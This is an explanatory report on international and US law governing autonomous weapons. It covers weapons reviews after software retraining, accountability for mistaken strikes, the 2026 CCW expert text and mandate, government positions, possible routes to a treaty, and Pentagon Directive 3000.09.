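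The evidence for a review includes the weapon's technical specification, how its makers trained it, the results of tests and simulations, and its likely effects on people and the environment. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a state may use a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a field commander could review a complex AI system, because she would rarely have engineers to question.

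Weapons reviews remain difficult even when engineers take part. A classifier might separate soldiers from civilians in every test for reasons that nobody can explain, and Buchan warns that such success may be luck. An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software misclassifies it as a military transport. Buchan expects the technical experts to convince the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure.

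A weapons review judges a weapon by its normal or expected use. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does with blinding lasers, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They also check whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC thinks that a weapon whose targeting changes through machine learning after launch would probably fail this last test. The outcome depends heavily on the use that reviewers assume, so an approval that assumes open desert is little help to a commander in a city.

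Reviewers set *conditions* when a weapon would be lawful in some circumstances but not in others. They might allow it only for defence, only in stable and predictable surroundings, or only under direct human control at all times. If no condition would make its use lawful, the state may not field the weapon. The conditions are the most useful product of the review for a commander, provided they are specific, such as "do not use within two miles of a town" rather than "use in accordance with the law of war".

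### When a retrained munition counts as new

Suppose an army has reviewed and fielded a munition that attacks tanks. The enemy starts welding metal cages onto its tanks, and the munition fails to recognize many of them. Engineers retrain the target classifier on pictures of caged tanks and send the new software to the front. The warhead, engine and sensors stay the same.

The ICRC says that a state must carry out a new review if a modification alters a weapon's function or effects, including how it selects targets. Buchan would require one only for a "material" change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not qualify, but adapting software that defends a state's networks so that it pursues intruders into the attackers' networks would. He rejects continuous review of AI weapons throughout their service, whereas Australia's official 2024 guide extends review of autonomous weapons across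 their whole life.

Under any of these approaches, the munition needs a new review if the retraining has materially changed what it will attack. Nobody can know that without testing the munition. The invented figures below show how an improvement can be misleading.

| Test result | Old software | Retrained software |
|---|---|---|
| Caged tanks missed, out of 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked, out of 5,000 | 10 | 50 |
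| Total errors | 410 | 150 |

Total errors have fallen by more than 60%, so the engineers could truthfully report that the classifier has improved. But the munition now attacks civilian vehicles five times as often, perhaps because it mistakes farm trailers with metal frames for caged tanks. That change is material to distinction, and the munition should count as new.

The army would have to test the classifier again on ordinary tanks, decoys and civilian vehicles as well as on caged tanks, in conditions like those where it plans to use the munition. It would not have to repeat the blast tests, because the warhead has not changed. But it should reconsider any condition that relied on the old error rate. If the first review allowed the munition near farms because it attacked only 1 civilian vehicle in 500, that permission no longer has a basis.

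Such testing is slow. To be 95% confident that the munition attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, the army would need about 3,000 independent trials in a row without a mistake:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An army that retrains its software every few weeks may not wait for a full legal review of each update. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, whose code also keeps changing. As a workable compromise, the first review could set tests and error limits for later updates. The army would then need another full review only if an update failed to meet them or added a new type of target.

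### Which states carry out reviews

Fewer than 20 states are known to review new weapons, or less than one for every eight parties to the Protocol. Buchan cited this figure in 2026, but it comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) also reported that very few states were known to have a formal review procedure. The true number may be higher, since some states may conduct reviews without saying so.

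The United States and Israel are the only non-parties to the Protocol that Buchan knows to carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Some autonomous weapons also need separate approval from senior US officials. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call them a duty under customary law.

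Türkiye, another non-party, told the expert group that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It agreed to the group's wording on reviews only on the understanding that it was not admitting that a customary rule exists. Türkiye did not say in the statement whether or how it reviews its own weapons.

The ICRC argues that such states must still review their weapons, because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which bind all three, obliges them to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan agrees in part. He thinks Article 1 requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and only against the law of war, whereas Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers every international rule that binds the state. On his reading, a state not bound by Article 36 could spend years developing an unlawful weapon before it had to review it.

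States that do review weapons usually keep the results secret, so reviews, like other internal testing rules, help commanders far more than rivals. Australia has published its procedure, and France has proposed that states exchange information about theirs. Knowing a state's procedure would give a rival some reason to believe that lawyers examine each weapon, but the rival still wouldn't know what the lawyers found, what conditions they attached or whether the army follows them.

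### Responsibility when a system errs

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders, and under Additional Protocol I it may have to pay compensation for violations. It is still responsible if software chose the target. The general law of state responsibility does not require proof of intent unless the broken rule does.

A claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule, and a mistaken strike does not always prove that. If the commander took every feasible precaution and had good reason to expect a lawful strike, the deaths may not be a violation. The best evidence would usually be the weapons review, the test results and the weapon's data, all of which the state holds. Few courts could order the state to hand them over.

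Convicting an individual is harder. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires knowledge that the attack will cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who sent a munition to attack tanks but hit a school bus probably had neither that intent nor that knowledge.

A prosecutor might instead try to prove recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for wilful attacks on civilians in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. But under the International Criminal Court's statute, the accused must generally mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who knows that her munition errs once in a hundred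 launches is aware of the risk, but she does not expect this launch to go wrong.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Law at the Speed of AI* that organisations that deploy AI agents cannot plead that an unpredictable system surprised them, much as Holland Michel concludes about commanders. But they are writing about civil liability, where it can be enough that a careful person would have foreseen the harm. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show what the accused actually realised. A written review can help prove this. If it lists the conditions in which the munition mistakes trailers for tanks, a commander who received it cannot plausibly say that she didn't know about them.

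Command responsibility does little to close the accountability gap. The doctrine makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This is easier to prove than intent, but it requires that somebody committed a crime. A munition cannot commit one, and if the operator who launched it made an honest mistake, there is no crime for which the commander could be liable. The doctrine works better when operators knowingly launch munitions at civilians and their commander ignores reports of the attacks.

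### Whether existing law is enough

Some states believe existing law is sufficient. Its rules apply to any technology, and they already forbid attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Defenders of this view can add that about 150 parties to the Protocol have no known system for reviewing weapons, so carrying out existing duties might achieve more than writing new ones.

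The usual reply is that states read the existing rules differently. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (Afina, 2025) reports on UNIDIR's consultations with governments and experts. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues' summary of the findings, many of the disagreements are much older than autonomous weapons, but the weapons make them worse. One example is the dispute over how to count military advantage. Because of it, two armies could launch the same munition over the same town with the same information, and one could break the law as the other understands it. Supporters of a treaty also argue that governments wrote the rules when only people made these judgements, and that separate national solutions would diverge.

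The reply is stronger for strategic predictability than for operational predictability. A defence ministry can decide how it interprets the law, write that interpretation into orders and train its commanders to follow it, so they will know what to do. But a rival cannot predict a state's conduct from a shared rule without knowing how that state interprets it.

UNIDIR's scenario compendium, by Persi Paoli and colleagues, could help with both problems. UNIDIR previewed it in Geneva in March 2026 as a "field manual", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and published it in June. The scenarios take place in two fictional wars, one between the states of Alpha and Beta and the other between Alpha and an armed group. Each scenario sets out a mission, its targets and several ways an autonomous weapon might be used. Details such as the reliability of intelligence or the presence of civilians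 come in favourable, adverse and uncertain versions. Questions about the law follow, but the compendium does not answer them.

A ministry can ask whether a commander could lawfully use a weapon it already has in a given scenario. The army with the retrained munition, for example, could compare the old and new software in the same village, first with the civilians gone and then with some still there. Or the ministry can start from the mission and work out what a lawful weapon would need, such as a certain sensor accuracy or a way for a person to override it. Every scenario raises the question of whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as an ordinary weapon used for the same purpose.

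The compendium is too new for anyone to know whether it will improve reviews. It might also make states a little more predictable to each other, because two governments can compare their answers about Alpha and Beta without revealing anything about their own weapons. UNIDIR ran four workshops using its scenarios for delegates at the expert group's final session. Persi Paoli and colleagues encourage states to say whether an answer is their national position, a hypothetical analysis or a first thought. A rival that believed a stated national position could plan around it, but would be unwise to rely on a hypothetical analysis or a first thought.

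## Proposed international rules on autonomous weapons

Because states read the existing law of war differently, most governments in the Geneva talks now want rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text that all the others accept. The convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty hope to add one on autonomous weapons.

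Until 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts worked under one-year mandates. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a former member of the US delegation, explains that this was inefficient because late on the final night the group would adopt whatever language everyone could accept, drop the rest, and start again the next year. The CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) states that in November 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

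The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired it, put forward a draft during the second session of 2024 and kept revising it until the final week. On Thursday 3 September 2026, France's delegate called the draft "a compilation of different elements that could constitute an instrument going forward", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). On Friday, the last day, in den Bosch suspended the session and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps the official date unchanged while delegates negotiate past midnight. They adopted their report, which has no legal force, by consensus in the early hours of Saturday.

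### Which weapons the text covers

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), as it stood on 18 December 2025, covered any combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Delegates found this passage hard to settle. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that the chair rewrote it during the September 2025 session and that delegates then discussed alternative wording from the ICRC. According to UNODA, the chair was still suggesting changes on 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session. Part of the difficulty is that autonomy is a set of capabilities rather than a type of object, like a mine, and these capabilities may depend on computers and sensors far from the warhead.

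A few hours before the group adopted its report, its chair, in den Bosch, put on record how delegates had understood the passage. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that a system's capabilities are what matter. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On the chair's reading, if an army buys a loitering munition with an autonomous mode and orders its crews never to switch that mode on, the munition still counts as an autonomous weapon when the army uses it. A test of purpose might have let the army exclude the munition by calling the autonomous mode a backup.

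The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to mark an exception. He said it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If a commander sees six tanks at a river crossing and sends a munition to destroy those six, she has chosen the targets, and the weapon apparently falls outside the text. The text applies if she sends the munition to look for tanks along the river, because the munition then selects the targets.

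That distinction is sensible because in the first case she has decided whom to attack. But the same munition can do both jobs, and it's hard to see how an exception based on how people use a weapon fits a test based on what it can do. No delegate objected to the chair's reading when he invited comments, though Türkiye recorded its view that the passage is descriptive and leaves future understandings open.

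### Bans on some weapons, limits on the rest

Most proposed treaties take a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. Human Rights Watch (2022) wanted to ban systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and to require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, regards this approach as common ground that states have already reached in their discussions.

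The experts' text has this structure, but its bans are much milder. Under the December draft, states could not use an autonomous weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. They also could not aim one at civilians, or use one if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The law of war already forbids all of this, so a government that obeys it would give up no weapon by accepting these bans. However, the ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated does give a ministry's testers something specific to look for.

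The ICRC said in August 2026 that the text should do more than restate existing law, and again proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Some of its reasons concerned use outside the battlefield. Police forces might adopt such weapons, though human rights law generally lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might get hold of them. Den Bosch's and Human Rights Watch's summaries of the adopted report don't mention such a ban.

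Two other limits were dropped during the negotiations. The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC took to mean things that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft omitted this restriction. The December draft also required states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch removed this paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that transferred weapons would be diverted to others.

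### Control, judgement and accountability

Most states in the group wanted the text to require meaningful human control. According to Just Security, the United States and other opponents argue that the phrase is unsuitable for a binding rule because its meaning varies between states and contexts. The December draft instead required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the start of the final session, the wording was "human judgment and control with regard to LAWS", with a note that this did not imply constant direct control. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting on 8 September that the adopted version required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict.

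The practical measures attached to this requirement would be more useful to a commander. The December draft required the people responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects, which they could do by limiting its types of target, where and how long it operated, and how many attacks it could make by itself. The weapon was not allowed to change its mission significantly without human intervention, even through machine learning. Someone had to be able to deactivate it in time, or it had to be able to destroy or disable itself.

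The July draft still listed four measures, and the ICRC urged states to keep all the detail. In den Bosch later replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous. However, lawyers already disagree about which changes to a weapon are material.

States also interpret the requirement differently. Türkiye's delegate said it allows a weapon to act autonomously, for example to navigate or protect itself, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Russia's delegate said human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control.

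The accountability rules start from the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The December draft required states to operate autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command. They were also supposed to give crews suitable training and controls they could understand. Each state would need an effective internal procedure for investigating possible violations of the law. These investigations could help an army learn why a weapon hit the wrong vehicle, but outsiders would depend on whatever the army chose to publish. In September the chair shortened one of the closing paragraphs further, to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

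### Why limits on area and time matter

A commander can sometimes protect civilians more by shrinking the search area than engineers can by improving the sensor. Take a munition that attacks every vehicle it classifies as military. It recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If the area contains 5 military and 50 civilian vehicles, the commander should expect:

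5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct strikes

50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mistaken strikes

The mistaken share is 0.5 ÷ (4.5 + 0.5), or 10%.

Suppose she instead draws a larger area that includes a town, with 500 civilian vehicles but still only 5 military ones. The munition should now make 500 × 0.01 = 5 mistaken strikes. The software is as accurate as before, but the share of its strikes that hit civilian vehicles should now be 5 ÷ (4.5 + 5), or about 53%.

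A longer operating time can have the same effect. If 45 more civilian vehicles drive into the small area every hour, a munition that circles for ten hours will encounter 500 in total.

| Situation, with 5 military vehicles | Correct strikes | Mistaken strikes | Mistaken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 500 civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |
| 500 civilian vehicles, false alarms cut to 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
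| 500 civilian vehicles, no more than two strikes | about 0.9 | about 1.1 | 53% |

To bring the share back to 10% in the larger area, engineers would have to make the software ten times less prone to false alarms. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, whereas the commander can redraw the area in minutes. A cap on the number of strikes reduces how many civilian vehicles the munition can hit, but each strike remains just as likely to be wrong.

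A small area isn't necessarily safer, though. The share of strikes that are mistaken depends on the ratio of civilian to military vehicles, so a few city streets may be worse than a hundred square miles of desert. That is a good reason for the December draft to leave out figures for area and time. Without such figures, each army would have to work out its own limits for each mission, and a rival would not know those limits even if it knew the army had accepted the rule.

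### The words that negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also found that negotiators had cut references to ethical considerations and to design and development, and had narrowed the text from all international law to the law of war.

The earlier drafts support this account, but the four words about machine performance were added later than the rest. The December draft referred to ethics, design and development but contained none of the four. They entered the text in 2026, and the ICRC cited them from a paragraph of the July draft. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on 3 September that some delegations did not accept that the paragraph's terms were agreed terms in the law of war or had a shared meaning. He had kept the paragraph and added explanations, so the four words disappeared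 in the last day and a half of the talks.

It is only partly clear which states wanted them removed. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but doesn't attribute each deletion to a state. Austria's delegate complained a few days later that a few delegations, which he did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

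There was a reasonable case against the four words. Nobody has agreed how to measure predictability, and a strict rule on explainability might exclude a classifier that performs well for reasons its makers cannot explain. But the remaining wording is weak. As In den Bosch summarised it, it requires that people *can* understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A state might meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if nobody read it. The December draft would have required states to ensure that people *did* understand them, through testing, guidance and training. In den Bosch said he changed the wording because understanding is difficult to ensure.

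Understanding a weapon also does not make it reliable. A commander may know that her munition confuses farm trailers with tanks in heavy rain. A reliability rule would push her ministry to fix the fault or restrict the munition, whereas the adopted wording may require only that she can find out about the fault. Existing law would still forbid her to launch the munition among farms in such rain. Investigators probably have the most to lose from the removal of traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a system acted as it did.

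The cuts to the language on design and development may be less serious than they seem. In den Bosch said the adopted measures apply at various stages of a weapon's life, and Türkiye's statement refers to a paragraph on legal reviews, which can begin during a weapon's development. Limiting the text to the law of war has a clearer drawback, because it leaves out the police use of autonomous weapons, which worries the ICRC.

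### A mandate to develop an instrument

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their text and decide how to continue. Before the conference met, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The proposal did not get consensus. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

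The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Under the new mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how to apply and implement the law of war to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. Anews reports that in 2028 the experts are expected to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that an agreement to keep talking creates no new restrictions by itself.

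The mandate is still an advance on the previous one. The experts previously had to formulate elements without prejudging their legal nature, but now they must produce an instrument and say what it should be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. But the group works by consensus, so the states that would not negotiate a treaty in 2026 can also refuse to recommend one in 2028. The focus on applying existing law also suits those states, because they say existing law is enough.

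Stop Killer Robots complained that the conference excluded civil society and observers from many of the discussions. These groups had been able to question the chair earlier in the year. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes an online consultation in January where the chair showed observers his changes to the draft.

### Where governments stand

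Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to limit. It wants the talks to stay in a CCW group that remains a forum for discussion.

The United States also opposes a binding agreement. Just Security describes a wider group of states, including several major military powers, that are not convinced new law is needed. They are reluctant to limit technology that could give them a military advantage or allow more discriminate attacks.

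India's position is less clear. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quotes Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, which lists India, the United States, Russia and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. Lex International also criticised these governments, so this is an opponent's account of India's position rather than India's own.

In September, China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" for emerging technologies within the CCW and called for a mandate that everyone could accept. This careful wording would fit either a binding protocol or a declaration.

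Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' text but said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Its delegate also said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Without that access, outsiders would struggle to check whether a state had really disabled an autonomous function.

Ukraine was not one of the seven sponsors of the treaty proposal, and press reports on the conference do not list it among the main opponents. It has reason to be cautious, because a treaty that Ukraine accepted and Russia rejected would restrict only one side in the war.

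Support for a treaty grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW parties. At the November conference, more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots. Some of this last increase may come from the broader criterion, since a government can favour a treaty without being ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

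Austria's delegate made the supporters' case most directly, telling the September meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle the open issues and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC thought the July draft incomplete but good enough to start from, and wanted negotiations in 2027.

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In October 2026, 163 states supported the latest one in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, up from 156 for a similar text the year before. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which could be a declaration, so these states don't necessarily all want a treaty. The resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate, but the level of support suggests that its backers could win a vote if they moved the talks to New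 York.

### Routes to a treaty

The new mandate leaves open the option of a sixth CCW protocol. The great advantage of this route is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part in the talks, though any of them can block an agreement. In 2022 Human Rights Watch thought that progress towards a treaty in the CCW was unlikely because its members lacked a common purpose, relied on consensus, had no deadlines and sometimes restricted participation. The text agreed in 2026 suggests that this judgement was slightly too pessimistic about substance, but the talks have not yet produced a treaty.

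Article 8(2) of the convention allows a majority of the parties, as long as they number at least 18, to require a conference to negotiate a new protocol. According to Just Security, such a majority probably exists already. The convention has 128 parties, so 65 would be enough, and Human Rights Watch counted 70 in favour of negotiations. Some of those 70 might still hesitate to force a conference on an ally.

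Convening a conference would also be easier than getting it to adopt a protocol. Under Article 8(2), a conference adopts a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Supporters could argue for a vote, but opponents would almost certainly contest that argument.

The General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. A conference adopted that treaty in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

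Willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own. In the 1990s, after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada invited other governments to write a treaty outside it, which they finished in 1997. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as evidence that states can make law faster without requiring consensus.

The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine ban. Its supporters argue that a ban can restrain even countries that have not joined, by making a weapon disreputable. The evidence is mixed. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, but in 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

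Just Security warns that a treaty made outside the CCW might also split the law of war and make it harder for NATO forces to operate together. For example, one ally's commander might be unable to use a munition that another ally considers lawful. Such a treaty could make its members' conduct more predictable, but rivals mostly worry about the states that would stay out.

### Leaving the landmine ban

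A treaty also matters when a state no longer wants to comply. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. ThePrint attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats.

Under Article 20 of the treaty, a state that wants to leave must notify the other parties, the treaty's depositary and the UN Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state then at war remains bound until the war ends. All five states followed this procedure and were out by the end of February 2026. Other countries, including Russia, therefore knew months in advance when the five states' obligations would end. A government that has only made a political declaration can usually change its policy immediately, without telling anyone.

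A CCW protocol would give rivals even more warning of a withdrawal, because a party must give a year's notice to leave the convention. It would also remain bound if it were fighting when the year ended.

A country that withdraws from the landmine ban can face a practical delay as well as a legal one before it can use mines again. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines, so it had to make or buy new ones before it could lay any. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not create this practical delay. If a navy had complied by disabling the autonomous mode on its munitions, it might be able to restore that mode with a software update on the day its withdrawal notice period ended. It could also prepare the update in secret, so its rivals might get no warning other than the notice period.

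None of these provisions could keep the five states in the mine ban treaty once they had decided that they needed mines against a neighbour that had never joined. The rule on wartime withdrawal did not hold Ukraine to its obligations either. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not complete a withdrawal until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Other parties could object, but they could not make Ukraine comply. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia would put similar pressure on Russia's neighbours, most of all on a country that Russia was already attacking.

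## National laws and military directives

Until states agree on a treaty, the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons are those that governments write for their own armed forces. The fullest public example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department's leaders issued it as a standing order to everyone who works there, without a vote in Congress.

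The US Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012. Writing in *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the 2023 reissue the first major update since then. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new text, played down the changes. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

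### One weapon's path through the Pentagon

Suppose the US Army wants a munition that flies over a set area for half an hour, looks for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds. Officials must first classify it under the directive, which defines autonomous weapons in the usual way. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or, as in the Geneva text, specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Army's munition is autonomous because it searches for a type of target.

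Missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. Under the directive, they count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. The same missile fired with looser tactics would presumably be autonomous. The classification therefore depends partly on training manuals, though commanders may not use a weapon outside its category without approval.

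Both kinds of weapon must allow their users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up an ambiguity that dates from 2012. The phrase could be defended on the grounds that a ship under missile attack and a munition over farmland need different levels of judgement, so no fixed rule would suit both, but it also lets the department decide whether it has met its own standard.

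The directive's detailed requirements are more useful to a commander. The munition must complete its attacks within the time and area she intended. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require AI to be traceable and reliable.

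Negotiators cut terms including explainability, traceability and reliability from the Geneva text, which Human Rights Watch says the United States helped to weaken. The Pentagon has used much the same terms in its own rules for years, so it may object less to the ideas than to committing to other governments to follow them.

Three senior officials must then approve the munition before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

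| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, use and surroundings |
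| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

For most weapons, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, by which time engineers may have built and flown a prototype. Horowitz told reporters that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work. Officials at the directive's first review may therefore face a program that already has contractors and supporters.

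The tests must include adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures, and the testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so it does not specify whether the munition may attack one civilian vehicle in 500 or only one in 5,000. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

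The directive gives clearer guidance than Article 36 does if the enemy welds cages onto its tanks and the Army retrains the munition's software. Testers must check that changes made after the initial operational tests have not degraded critical safety features. The munition needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Cages are a new countermeasure, so the retrained munition may need a new review, but someone in the department still has to decide whether the difference is substantial.

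### Exemptions and the waiver

Four categories of weapon can skip the senior reviews, though they still need testing, a legal review and the department's ordinary approvals. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that select only objects as targets and defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The third is operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles against objects. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

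The 2023 version added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which could matter in a crisis. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat in a disputed strait might carry a gun that fires automatically at approaching craft. The gun seems to need no senior review if an operator can intervene and it selects only objects as targets. But the object might be a speedboat with a crew, and its government might treat the shots as an act of war. The exemption for crewed ships covers only defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but the one for uncrewed vessels has no such limit.

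The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters probably belongs to the last group unless it is part of a weapon.

If there is an urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. As the directive is worded, a waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the department to announce them.

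### What the directive does not require

The directive does not require anyone to approve each strike, or even watch it. It defines supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so the Army could seek approval for a munition that nobody can contact after launch. The commander would exercise judgement by choosing the weapon, area and time. Horowitz said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and that includes weapons that target people.

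The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover law enforcement, border control or the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad. The department approves foreign sales through its existing export procedures. Human Rights Watch objects that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

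Inside the department, compliance depends on officials having the time and expertise to check it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of 10 officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that helps officials apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts.

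The survey suggests that some of the monitoring on which Directive 3000.09 relies may not happen. It doesn't show that officials break the directive, because the principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects. Testing may also suffer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

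### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is part of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum replaced one that the previous president had issued about 19 months earlier.

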